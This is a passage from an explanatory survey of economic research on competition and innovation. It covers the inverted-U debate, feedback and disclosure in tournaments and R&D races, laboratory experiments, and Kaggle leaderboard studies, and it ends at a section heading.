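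After two of the original authors won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data in a blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). According to Gelman, the original method was designed for simple counts and could make the estimates look too precise. Correcting this problem in a version that ignored differences between industries made the margins of error about three times as large, and the inverted U was no longer clear. It reappeared when Gelman allowed for those differences.

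Gelman also worried that the original curve was a quadratic, which has to turn down somewhere if it flattens at all. The reanalysis used two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so the fitted curve could level off instead. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman put the probability that innovation rises and then falls at over 99 percent.

That result holds only if every industry follows a curve of the same shape. The blog post adds that few observations come from highly competitive industries, so how patents are counted in just a couple of industries determines the downward slope. Gelman also doubted that changes in an industry's patents measure changes in its innovation well. He concluded that the inverted U is a real pattern in these data but poor evidence for a general claim about competition.

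Studies of American manufacturing disagree even about the direction of the effect. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used patents from listed manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Hashmi suggested that British industries might be more neck-and-neck than American ones, and showed that without the one-step limit the model can produce a rise, a fall or an inverted U, depending on how close the firms are. But Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, found that technological progress, measured by both patents and productivity, was faster in more competitive industries. A difference between Britain and America cannot explain this disagreement, because both studies used American data.

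Griffith and Van Reenen describe a similar puzzle, in which growing competition from Chinese imports led European firms to patent more in some research and American firms to patent less in other research. Both groups of researchers suggested that Europe was on the rising side of the inverted U, because its markets were less competitive to begin with, and that the United States was on the falling side. This may be right, but an inverted U can fit almost any pair of results unless researchers establish beforehand which side each country is on.

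More recent studies have found the inverted U in broader samples. *Revisiting the innovation-competition nexus* (Cincera, Ince and Santos, 2024) found it among the world's largest corporate spenders on research between 2007 and 2016, measuring innovation by that spending. *Competition–Innovation Nexus* (2023) found it in the innovation spending of more than 90,000 European firms. But *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation*, which covers 68 countries from 1991 to 2015, found that firms patented more under stricter competition laws.

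Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", though more competition goes with more innovation on average. The evidence is stronger for the rising side than for the falling side. In a study of hard-disk makers that they discuss, innovation increased with the second and third firms in the industry, then roughly levelled off. They also review a study by Beneito and colleagues, which found that innovation rose steadily with competition in Spain and suggested why followers might not slow down. A follower that risks bankruptcy may innovate just to survive, whereas in the 2005 model it can stay behind forever at no cost.

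Most of this research measures how competitive a market is, and much less of it measures how close the rivals are. Atalar (2026) combines the two in a model of international trade, in which the supplier with the best price for its quality wins all of a buyer's orders for a given input. Domestic suppliers of middling productivity invest more in innovation than the least or most productive ones. Researchers who study real industries cannot choose which firms are level, but Aghion and co-authors could in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), a laboratory test of the step-by-step model.

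## Tournaments in which an organiser decides what to reveal

A manager who must promote one of two employees usually knows better than they do which of them is ahead, and can tell them halfway through the year or wait until the decision. In the races and markets above, nobody chose what to show the rivals. When a tournament has an organiser, economists can keep the prize and rules fixed and vary only what the organiser tells the contestants.

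*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) models two contestants who compete over two stages. In each stage, a contestant's score is their effort plus luck, and the higher total score wins the prize. Only the organiser sees the first-stage scores. Before the contest starts, the organiser announces a feedback policy and then sticks to it. The policy might be to reveal the exact gap between the scores (full feedback), nothing (no feedback), or something in between, such as who is leading but not by how much.

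In the second stage, both contestants work equally hard whatever the organiser reveals. Extra effort helps a contestant only if it changes who wins, and a small increase is as likely to save the leader from losing as to make the follower win. Under most common distributions of luck, that increase is more likely to change the result when the gap is small. A large gap therefore discourages both contestants equally, whereas in the tug-of-war of Harris and Vickers the leader works harder than the follower.

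### Why the cost of effort decides the result

Suppose the gap after the first stage is equally likely to be small or large. One more unit of effort adds 0.4 to a contestant's expected winnings if the gap is small and 0.1 if it is large. With full feedback, contestants work until the cost of the next unit (the marginal cost) reaches 0.4 if the gap is small or 0.1 if it is large. With no feedback, they work until it reaches the average, 0.25.

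Feedback thus raises or lowers the reward for effort without changing its average. The effect on average effort depends on how the marginal cost of effort rises, as three cost rules show.

| Cost of effort *e* | Marginal cost | Effort, small gap | Effort, large gap | Average with feedback | Effort without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*²/2 | *e* | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| *e*³/3 | *e*² | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
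| 2*e*√*e*/3 | √*e* | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |

With the first rule, effort equals the marginal gain, so average effort is 0.25 with or without feedback. With the second, effort is the square root of the marginal gain. News of a small gap raises effort by 0.132 from the no-feedback level, but news of a large gap lowers it by 0.184, so feedback reduces average effort by 5 percent. With the third, effort is the square of the marginal gain. News of a small gap then raises effort by more than news of a large gap lowers it, and feedback increases average effort by 36 percent.

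Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, generalises this. If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, giving no feedback produces the highest average effort. If it rises at a decreasing rate, full feedback does. If it rises at a constant rate, as with *e*²/2, every policy produces the same average effort.

Aoyagi shows that in a symmetric equilibrium, contestants do not work harder in the first stage to influence the announcement. Extra early effort makes the second stage easier for a contestant who turns out to be ahead, because it widens the gap, and harder for one who turns out to be behind, because it narrows the gap. A contestant is equally likely to be ahead or behind, so the two effects cancel.

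A large gap discourages contestants under all three cost rules, but revealing the gap leaves average effort unchanged under the first rule, lowers it under the second and raises it under the third. An organiser who hides large gaps to avoid discouraging contestants must also hide small ones, which would have spurred them on, so the discouragement effect alone does not justify secrecy. The worked examples of races in earlier sections all use the first rule, so in this model the organiser's choice would not change average effort. Aoyagi notes that economists disagree about the curvature of marginal cost in practice, and considers it too early to draw practical lessons.

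If marginal cost rises faster and faster at low effort but more slowly at high effort, full feedback can be beaten by a mixed policy, in which the organiser gives the exact gap when it is small and otherwise says only that it is large. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) extends the averaging argument to teams that fight a series of battles. Whether players should hear earlier results again depends on the curvature of costs.

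Feedback can make contestants worse off even when it leaves average effort unchanged. With an effort cost of *e*²/2, working at 0.4 half the time and 0.1 the other half has an average cost of 0.0425. This is 36 percent more than the 0.03125 for working steadily at 0.25, although total effort and the chance of winning are the same. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, which models time as continuous, finds that a progress report always harms the contestants. The report's timing changes the size of its effect on total effort but not the direction, and the effect is largest at some point after halfway.

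These results also depend on luck. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, remove it by having two players spend money in two stages and giving the prize to whoever spends more in total. Expected spending then adds up to the value of the prize under any of the policies they study. Suppose the prize is $100 and one player opens with a visible $30 while the other spends nothing. Each then adds nothing with a probability of 30 percent, and otherwise raises their total to somewhere between $30 and $100. The leader spends $54.50 on average and the follower $45.50, which still makes $100. (In their laboratory test, too, the policy had no detectable effect on total spending.)

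### Whether contestants can believe the organiser

All of this assumes that the organiser keeps to the policy. A manager who is free to say anything will always report whatever makes the employees work hardest, usually that the contest is close. Employees who realise this will work as if they had heard nothing.

Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, points out that a manager who cannot lie but can choose each time whether to speak ends up revealing everything. The manager would certainly announce a tie. Employees who hear nothing can therefore rule out a tie, which gives the manager a reason to announce a very small gap too. The same reasoning applies to each larger gap, until silence can only mean the largest one. The argument weakens if the manager sometimes has nothing to report, because silence may then mean only that the manager has no information.

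A policy of silence therefore works only if the organiser commits to staying silent even when the news would help. Aoyagi suggests handing the evaluation to a personnel department that gains nothing from the employees' extra effort, or relying on the organiser's wish to protect its reputation.

### When contestants do not know how able they are

Ederer adds ability, which neither the contestants nor the organiser can observe. If ability adds to a contestant's output, the result still depends only on the cost of effort, because ability does not change what extra effort achieves. But if ability multiplies effort, contestants learn about their productivity as well as their position from a progress report.

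For example, suppose one contestant has an ability of 1 and the other an ability of 3. Each exerts effort equal to the ability they believe they have, and produces output equal to their true ability times their effort. Without feedback, both believe their ability is 2, so each exerts effort of 2 and their combined output is 2 + 6 = 8. If feedback reveals their true abilities, the weaker one exerts effort of 1 and the stronger one 3, and their combined output is 1 + 9 = 10. Total effort is 4 in both cases, but with feedback more of it comes from the stronger contestant, whose effort produces more.

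Contestants also work harder before the report, because a good early score makes the rival doubt their own ability and slow down. Each contestant expects the other to do this, so neither is fooled, but the organiser still gets the extra work.

In Ederer's model, full feedback is the better policy if the cost of effort *e* is *e*²/2 and luck is uniformly distributed, so that the gap between contestants does not by itself affect effort. With the more realistic normal distribution, a large gap discourages both contestants, and either policy can be better. In one numerical example, a contestant with a large lead works more than twice as hard as the one behind, and full feedback raises total output. When the variance in ability is half as large, full feedback lowers total output. But more variation in ability does not always favour feedback, because the differences in effort can become too large.

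*Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments* (Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2011) models a tournament in which each contestant either succeeds or fails in each stage. In this model, the organiser's best policy is to disclose the intermediate results only if everyone has performed poorly. Policies that raise effort in the final stage may weaken the incentive to work in earlier stages.

Contestants who know they are tied must put a lot of effort into the final stage. Expecting this after both fail gives them more reason to avoid failing, but expecting it after both succeed would make success worth less to them. The organiser therefore does better to reveal a tie only when both have failed. Contestants who hear nothing can still infer that at least one of them has succeeded.

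### When nobody knows whether the goal is possible

A rival's failure improves a contestant's position, but it may also suggest that the goal is impossible. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) study an organiser who wants an innovation and benefits only from the first success. They find that hiding results can help the organiser, but only if the prize is also shared among the contestants who succeed.

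Suppose there is an even chance that the innovation is possible. If it is, a contestant who works for a year has a two-in-three chance of success. There are two contestants, they have two years, a year's work costs each of them $20,000, and the prize is $270,000. The organiser could publish the results each year and give the whole prize to whoever succeeds first. Both contestants then work in the first year. If both fail, the chance that the innovation is possible falls to 10 percent. A contestant who worked for another year could then expect to win $12,000 if both continued, or $18,000 if the other stopped. Both amounts are less than the $20,000 cost, so both contestants stop. The organiser therefore has a 44 percent chance of getting the innovation.

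Now suppose the organiser hides the results until the end and splits the prize equally among all who succeed. A contestant who failed in the first year thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the rival succeeded. If the rival did, the innovation is certainly possible, and a second year is worth $90,000 because it offers a two-in-three chance of half the prize. Otherwise, a second year is worth $12,000, as before. On average it is worth $25,000, so the contestant keeps going, and the organiser's chance of getting the innovation rises to 49 percent.

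Hiding the results without sharing the prize would lower the expected winnings from a second year to $10,000 if both contestants continued, because a rival who had already succeeded would have taken the whole prize. Sharing the prize but publishing the results would not help, because contestants who knew that both had failed would still expect only $12,000. If everyone knew from the start that the innovation was possible, the public winner-takes-all contest would always be best.

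In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study contests with an intermediate milestone that may be impossible to reach. Learning that a rival has reached it encourages contestants by proving that it is possible, but discourages them by showing that they are behind. The organiser can do best by staying silent for a time and then disclosing progress. During the silence, contestants cannot take the lack of news as a sign that the milestone is impossible. Awarding an intermediate prize can serve as the announcement. Netflix offered such a prize for the first 1 percent of the 10 percent improvement it sought in its film recommendations.

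### Feedback in real time

*Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2022) studies an organiser who wants as much work as possible from a fixed prize, rather than a single success. Everyone knows that success is possible, and the organiser can send messages at any moment. In all the contests that produce the most effort, the organiser tells contestants immediately of their own success.

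The news makes contestants stop working, but without it they would gradually come to suspect that they had already succeeded, and would need a growing reward to continue. They could then profit by holding back effort until the reward had grown.

An organiser can also decide when contestants learn whether a rival has succeeded. Suppose two contestants compete for $100,000, and each needs an average of ten weeks of work to succeed, at a cost of $75,000. One of the best designs runs in cycles of about seven weeks, which gives each contestant a 50% chance of succeeding in a cycle. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, the contest ends and the successful contestants share the prize. Otherwise, a new cycle begins.

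A contestant who succeeds is equally likely to win the full $100,000 prize or half of it, so success is worth $75,000 on average, just enough to justify the work. The organiser must say nothing about rivals during a cycle, because a contestant who knew that the other had succeeded could win only $50,000 and would stop. The two contestants together put in 13.3 weeks of work on average, compared with 10 weeks in a contest that ends at the first success.

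Ely and colleagues also found that the quickest way to get this much work is to wait for a set number of successes and then give the other contestants one last chance. In the example, the first success would start a countdown of about four weeks. If the other contestant succeeded in that time, they would receive $75,000 and the first to succeed would keep $25,000. This contest lasts 8.3 weeks on average, compared with 9.2 weeks with cycles. It also works whatever contestants hear about each other, because a success is worth $75,000 on average both before and during the countdown.

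### Telling a leader that a rival is catching up

In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2025) study a contest won by the first player to make two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader already has one breakthrough but procrastinates, giving too much weight to the immediate effort of working. The chaser has none and plans sensibly. The organiser can announce the chaser's first breakthrough at once or keep it secret.

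The leader waits until some point and then works until the end. If the organiser has promised to announce the chaser's progress, the leader can safely start later when there is no announcement and should start earlier when there is one. If the organiser keeps the chaser's progress secret, the leader increasingly suspects that the chaser has made progress and starts at a time between those two.

Secrecy never makes the chaser give up sooner, and can make the chaser persist longer, because a first breakthrough no longer alerts the leader. The effect on the leader is less clear, but in Chen and Liu's numerical results the leader starts earlier when breakthroughs are announced, unless the deadline is too short. An organiser who mainly wants the leader to work should therefore announce the breakthrough if there is plenty of time, while one who worries more that the chaser will quit should keep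 it secret.

### Rivals who reveal their own progress

Many races have no organiser, and the rivals themselves decide what to reveal. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, explains why a leader might publish early results even though they could help a rival. Publishing them signals that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the rival to quit.

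For example, suppose each firm's early results have a grade between 0 and 1. The finished product will be worth between that grade and 1, in millions of dollars, with every value in that range equally likely. Finishing it costs $600,000, and if both firms finish, each earns only 80 percent of its product's value. A follower that expects to be alone should continue with any grade above 0.2. If it knows that the leader is continuing, it needs a grade above 0.5. The leader's commitment therefore lowers the follower's chance of continuing, as estimated before the follower knows its own grade, from 80 to 50 percent, ignoring any help it gets from the published results.

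Gill suggests that Boeing may have had this motive when it publicised a new aircraft, the 7E7, in January 2003, five years before the plane was due to enter service. Boeing said in its press release that naming the aircraft signalled its commitment to developing it. Software companies also announce products long before they are ready, and competitors have accused Microsoft of announcing some that it had not yet developed. A leader may also publicise a pending patent application. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model this as an attempt to influence the follower's sales strategy and later research.

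Firms can also publish results to spoil a rival's patent. An invention must be new to qualify for a patent, so once a result is public, a rival has to improve on it to get one. A follower with little chance of overtaking the leader may publish to delay the leader. Gill reports that a page in the journal *Research Disclosure* cost only $120. American law at the time gave inventors a year to patent what they had published themselves, so a firm could obstruct its rivals without immediately giving up its own claim.

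When firms can choose to disclose, their rivals can learn from their silence. In Gill's model, if the firms' products would not compete too closely and development costs are moderate, a leader with poor results quits without saying anything. A leader with fairly good results publishes them to scare off the follower, but one with excellent results may keep them secret because publishing them would help the follower too much. Silence can therefore mean that the leader has given up or done extremely well. If the products would compete closely, the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so the leader can discourage the follower without publishing.

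A firm's silence can also mean different things at different points in a race. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), two firms do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early publishes the solution to claim the reward, but one that solves it later keeps the solution secret because its rival may soon lose hope and drop out.

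Suppose the stage has an even chance of being possible and, if it is possible, each firm has an even chance of solving it within a year. Suppose also that either firm would report a solution found in that year. If neither has reported one by the end of the year, each firm should put the chance that the stage is possible at 20 percent. A firm that knew only of its own failure should put the chance at 33 percent. Later in the race, a rival might hide a success, so its silence is weaker evidence of failure.

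Firms may also hide a discovery to stop a rival from changing its plans. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first search for a faster one. A firm that learns that its rival has found the faster technology may stop searching and try to finish first with the old one. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal the faster technology when the prize is very large and the law gives strong protection to firms that discovered it independently but did not patent it. With weaker protection, they patent the technology and license it to their rivals, which speeds up innovation. In this model, a firm that has already made the same discovery will always appeal against a rival's patent application, so if there is no appeal, the applicant can conclude that the other firm has not made the discovery.

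## Laboratory experiments on races and feedback

Economists study races in the laboratory by having volunteers, usually students, compete for money. They set the gap between the players and record every decision. With real firms, outsiders can rarely see how hard each one is working, and nobody can give one a head start to see how its rival responds.

Zizzo used this method to test the multi-stage race of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader should work harder than the follower and both should work harder as the gap closes. The students mostly did not behave that way. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers did not stop competing when the gap widened. Level players did invest more as they neared the finish, as the theory predicts. But players in general invested more as they progressed, so being level may have had little to do with this increase.

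### When followers give up

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more support for the usual pattern in a race without luck. Their 94 subjects in Montreal played 470 races, in a game much like the one with single steps and sprints that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed. In each round a player bought 0, 1 or 2 points, and 2 points cost four times as much as 1. The first to reach 16 points won the equivalent of 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied shared it. If both players bought points in the same round, each received an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

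Players could see each other's totals throughout. Kassab and Xie started some pairs level and gave one player in each of the other pairs a lead of two or four points. In equilibrium, level players both buy 2 points every round. A player who is two or more points behind quits at once, and the leader then saves money by buying 1 point at a time.

Players who were level bought the most, about 1.7 points a round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and about 0.9 for followers. Players who started with a lead won about 95 percent of the time, but followers did not give up nearly as soon as they should have.

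| Gap in points | Follower buys nothing | Follower buys 2 | Leader buys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

When the gap was five points or more, followers bought nothing 94 percent of the time. They therefore gave up gradually as they fell further behind, over a range of gaps where the theory predicts that every follower quits. Leaders who were two points ahead worked about as hard as players who were tied, presumably because their rivals were still chasing them.

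Kassab and Xie calculated that, when players started two points apart, the chase cost pairs 20 percent of their potential joint earnings in long races and 10 percent in short ones. The theory predicts no loss, because the follower should never start. Players may have learned this to some extent, since followers bought fewer points in the second half of a session, whether the session began with long or short races. Firms with experience of earlier races might give up sooner than students playing their first few.

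Subjects also invested more after a round in which both had received the extra point. Kassab and Xie take this as evidence that shared knowledge encourages research. But players received the point only if both had just invested, so investment may have been higher because both players in these pairs were still competing.

*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) found a similar pattern when subjects competed for a series of prizes with no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the costs or prizes determines whether the rivals keep competing or one of them settles into a permanent lead. The subjects responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player tended to become entrenched as leader. Investment was still highest when the players were close.

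### Level players and followers in a market

Players can also work harder when tied because tied players earn little. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* reports a test of this escape-competition effect with 86 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a step. A chance of *n* percent cost 0.06*n*² points, so a 20 percent chance cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96. The player ahead earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. Tied players earned 100 points each in the version representing perfect collusion and nothing in the version representing full competition. The player behind also had an extra 30 percent chance of catching up for free.

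The experimenters assigned the starting positions at random and analysed only first-round choices, so a difference between level players and followers could not come from the kind of people who fall behind. They also varied how long players could expect the game to last. It ended after each round with a probability of 80 percent in the short version and 10 percent in the long one. The changes that Aghion and co-authors report imply roughly these average investments, as the chance of success that players bought:

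| Expected length | Position | Collusion | Full competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Level | 28% | 38% |
| Long | Behind | 29% | 23% |
| Short | Level | 22% | 28% |
| Short | Behind | 25% | 14% |

Competition raised investment by level players and lowered it by followers, as the step-by-step model predicts. It lowered followers' investment less in the long games, where a follower who caught up had more time to take the lead. The students invested more when level than when behind only under full competition, when level players had low profits to escape. Under collusion, followers invested slightly more than level players.

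The short game is simple enough to solve for the choices that would have maximised the students' earnings. Under collusion, a step up is worth about 115 points to a level player or a follower, including its effect on later rounds, and the best available choice for both is a 10 percent chance. Under full competition, a step up is worth about 230 points to a level player, who should buy a 20 percent chance, and almost nothing to a follower, who should buy none. From collusion to full competition, the students changed their investment in the right direction, and followers changed theirs by about the right amount. But in every case the students bought much more than they should have, including followers under full competition, who bought a 14 percent chance.

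A second experiment, with 118 students, ran for 50 rounds and allowed gaps of more than one step. As competition increased from collusion to an intermediate level and then to full competition, pairs spent less of their time level with each other (the composition effect). But the leading player's final technology rose from 11.7 steps to 12.2 and then 13.5, so the falling side of the inverted U did not appear.

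In the first experiment, the leader could not invest, so the results cannot show whether leaders invest more than followers. Early in the second experiment, followers one step behind invested more when competition was tougher, and this reversed only near the end. This fits the idea that having a long time left offsets discouragement, though the players' earlier choices had determined who was behind.

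### Changing what players know

These experiments vary the gap or the profits and let both players see where they stand. Goel and colleagues instead varied the feedback, using the two-stage spending game described earlier, in which the player who spends more in total wins. They ran it with 180 students in Abu Dhabi for a prize of 20 dirhams, a little over $5. After the first stage, depending on the feedback policy, players learned their rival's exact bid, whether it was at least 5 dirhams, whether it was at least 10, or only who was ahead. Every student played five rounds under each of the four policies, with a new opponent each time.

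Pairs in Goel and colleagues' experiment spent between 7 and 9 percent more than the prize was worth, and the differences between feedback policies were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the margins of error allow for a difference of about 7 percent of the prize between announcing the exact bids and announcing only who was ahead. The result suggests that the amount of detail may not matter much to total spending. It does not show that announcing the gap has the same effect as giving no feedback, because players went without feedback only in practice rounds.

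A large gap in opening bids discouraged the player who was behind, but a small gap did not. When exact bids were public, a player who had opened with nothing then spent an average of 8.4 dirhams if the rival had also opened with nothing, 8.8 if the rival had bid 5, 7.8 if 10, and 5.4 if 15. These averages are fitted estimates and are imprecise.

Leaders deviated from the theory more than followers did. When the lead is 10 dirhams, the theory predicts that each player will stop bidding half the time. Followers stopped about 48 percent of the time, but leaders stopped only about 15 percent. Leaders added about 8 dirhams on average, compared with the predicted 2.50.

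*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) compares contests with and without a public leaderboard. Each of 96 students at Purdue University competed against one rival over ten rounds. In any round a player could pay $1 for a random draw, which represented an invention of uncertain quality, and the player with the best single draw at the end won $10. Players always knew their own best score. In half of the contests they also saw the best score so far, so they knew whether they were ahead.

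Showing the top score reduced the average number of draws per contest from 8.5 to 7.5. Hudja and colleagues also ran four-player contests with another 172 students and a $30 prize, and there showing the top score reduced the average from 18.8 to 14.9. Leaders who knew they were ahead mostly stopped, and followers gave up more often as the top score rose. Without the leaderboard, a player with a good score did not know whether it was good enough to win, so they had a reason to draw again.

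This effect depends on the deadline. Followers with only a few rounds left have little chance of beating a high score. In the theory that Hudja and colleagues tested, a leaderboard increases the number of draws if the contest is long enough. They chose a length at which it should reduce the number of draws, so the experiment confirms that a leaderboard can reduce effort, but not that it usually does. Lemus and Marshall found the opposite effect in student competitions on the website Kaggle. Players also learn from the top score how good the best invention is, not just who is ahead, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of relative standing.

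Results also vary by game in other tests that Hudja and colleagues review. Ludwig and Lünser found in 2012 that feedback in a two-stage contest changed the timing of people's effort but not the total. Deck and Kimbrough tested the contest of Halac and colleagues, in which nobody knows whether the innovation is possible, and found in 2017 that withholding information led to better results.

### Slightly behind and one set down

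The most famous claim about small gaps comes from *Can Losing Lead to Winning?* (Berger and Pope, 2011), which studied more than 18,000 professional basketball games. Teams one point behind at half-time won about 6 percentage points more often than the pattern at other scores would suggest. In accompanying experiments, people also worked harder after learning they were slightly behind.

The basketball result has not held up well. In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023) replicated it in men's professional games from the original period but not in games from other years, and they found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. If being slightly behind helps, the benefit is probably small.

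A larger setback seems to discourage people in contests made up of several battles. Malueg and Yates (2010) studied best-of-three tennis matches between evenly matched players. They concluded that the winner of the first set tried harder than its loser during the second set, and that both tried equally hard if the match went to a third. This matches the theory of races, but Malueg and Yates had to infer effort from results, and losing a set may also affect a player's confidence.

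### Whether the leader can afford to wait

The experiments show fairly consistently that effort is higher when rivals are close than when they are far apart. The evidence that effort peaks at an exact tie is weaker. In the Montreal experiment, leaders who were two points ahead tried as hard as tied players, and in the Abu Dhabi experiment, spending hardly changed until the gap was large.

Experiments differ on whether leaders work harder than followers, and much of the difference comes from the rules of each game. In Montreal, a leader who stopped buying points could not finish the race. At Purdue, a leader who did nothing would win unless a rival beat the top score, so followers had much more reason to act. In the sixth of ten rounds, when the top score was above 15, followers paid for another draw 37 percent of the time and leaders only 4 percent. A leader can also win by doing nothing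 in the Abu Dhabi spending game, where theory predicts that followers add more than leaders. The rules don't explain Zizzo's result as easily, because theory predicts that the leader works harder in that race.

Followers also do not usually give up as soon as a gap opens. In Montreal and Zurich, they kept spending when they had little or nothing to gain. One explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake, but Breitmoser and colleagues found that this explained little of the behaviour in their races. They could explain it better by assuming that players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more.

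When the best choice is to do nothing, any mistake means spending too much, which can look like enthusiasm. But in the four-player contests at Purdue, players should in theory nearly always draw while scores are low, so most mistakes meant drawing too little. The students made 28 percent fewer draws than predicted when they saw only their own scores. Hudja and colleagues raise a similar point about draws in the last round of their two-player contests.

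Some followers also kept going because of what they had already spent. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, followers who had already bid more were less likely to stop, although they could not recover that money. In the Purdue experiment, students who had shown the same tendency in a separate task drew more often when they were behind in four-player contests, but not in two-player ones.

The stakes were a few dollars, and students who fell behind had to stay until the session ended even if they dropped out. A firm that stays in a race must keep paying staff it could use elsewhere. In theory, this cost makes followers quit sooner, so the experiments probably understate how often real followers would drop out. Large companies may also make fewer careless mistakes than students with a minute to decide, although their managers can be just as reluctant to abandon a project they have already paid for.

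The students also knew the exact prize, costs and rules, and had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about their rivals. None of the feedback experiments described here tested how people respond to an estimate that might be wrong or out of date.

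## Public leaderboards in online innovation and prediction contests

On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, people compete for weeks or months while watching a public ranking that they know is slightly wrong. A sponsor might want to predict, for example, which drivers will make an insurance claim. Contestants build a model using records that include the answers, then use it to predict the answers for a second set of records without them. They can submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and Kaggle scores each submission immediately.

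Kaggle gives each submission two scores. It computes the public score from one part of the second set and shows it on a leaderboard. It computes the private score from the rest, reveals it only after the deadline, and uses it to determine the winners. Contestants do not know which records belong to which part.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests. The prize averaged about $30,000, and the average contest lasted 82 days and drew 894 teams, most with a single member. Public and private scores were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99. Even so, the team at the top of the final public leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests, and one winner had ranked 54th on that leaderboard.

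### Submitting again or quitting

Teams were more likely to quit after a submission that fell far short of the top score. An extra standard deviation of distance from the top raised the chance that a submission was the team's last by about 3 percentage points. This discouragement effect came from the weaker teams and was close to zero among the best quarter.

When a submission clearly raised the top score, total new submissions fell by about 2 percent, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5 percent more. Some of those teams may have reached the top ten only because they kept submitting, so this is weak evidence that a rival's success makes strong teams try harder.

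Every contest had a leaderboard, so the data could not show directly what would happen without one. Lemus and Marshall therefore built a model of the contests. In it, players are either strong or weak, and each joins at a random time. After every submission, a player learns the cost of another attempt and either makes it or quits for good. Each new attempt takes a random amount of time, and its score depends partly on luck, but strong players tend to score higher.

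Lemus and Marshall inferred the cost of a submission from when teams stopped submitting. A team that keeps submitting when it has little chance of winning must have a low cost per submission. The estimated cost averaged $171 per submission, and in most contests the teams' combined costs exceeded the prize. The model closely predicted the number of submissions in each contest, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual numbers.

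They then solved the model again with the leaderboard removed, so that players saw only their own scores. Contests with the leaderboard had 21 percent more submissions on average, mostly because strong players sent more, and the top score was 1.7 percent higher. Weak players seemed to send fewer, though that estimate was imprecise.

A leaderboard can raise or lower a contestant's incentive to make another attempt. In a hypothetical contest with a $1,000 prize, a contestant has a score of 80 and time for one more attempt, which is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The best rival has either 60 or 90, with equal probability. If the leaderboard shows that the rival has 60, the contestant is already winning and another attempt is worth nothing. If it shows 90, another attempt has a 10 percent chance of winning the prize, so it is worth $100. Without a leaderboard, the contestant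 doesn't know which score the rival has, so another attempt is worth the average of the two values, $50.

Without a leaderboard, the contestant stops if an attempt costs $75 and continues if it costs $25. With a leaderboard, the contestant continues at either cost when the rival is ahead and stops at either cost when the rival is behind. The leaderboard therefore increases the number of attempts when they are expensive and reduces it when they are cheap. This is the averaging argument from Aoyagi's tournaments, applied to a choice between continuing and quitting.

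Lemus and Marshall likewise found that, across the 57 contests, the leaderboard added more submissions where attempts cost more relative to the prize and where strong players' scores varied widely. When scores varied widely, the lead changed more often, so players who were behind had more reason to continue. A one-standard-deviation rise in either measure increased the leaderboard's effect by four or five submissions per team. But the two measures together explained only 17 percent of the variation between contests, and the leaderboard lowered the top score in about one contest in five.

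Cost also does not explain why a leaderboard reduced effort in the Purdue experiment, where an attempt cost a tenth of the prize, a much larger share than on Kaggle. The experiment's short deadline probably mattered more.

### A randomised trial

The simulated result depends on the model's assumptions, including that players do not get better with practice, so Lemus and Marshall also ran a trial on Kaggle with 220 students at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned the students to 44 contests of five players and showed a leaderboard in half of the contests. Players had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem, could submit up to ten times a day, and competed for a $50 gift card.

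Contests with a leaderboard received about 32 more submissions than those without one, which implies averages of about 39 and 8. Their top scores were higher by 0.057, or 30 percent of the average top score. About the same number of students took part in both groups, so the leaderboard worked by getting students to keep submitting.

This effect is far larger than the 21 percent in the simulation. One reason may be that the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback, whereas players in the simulation always knew their own scores. The trial may therefore have measured the effect of knowing how good one's own work is as well as how it compares with others' work. The same uncertainty applies to a 2011 study by Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, which Lemus and Marshall cite for its finding that a leaderboard made forecasts more accurate. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review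 of six contests, suggests that a drop in the public score may warn contestants that their model fits their own test data too closely. A contestant could get that warning without seeing anyone else's score.

### Fewer logos, but better ones

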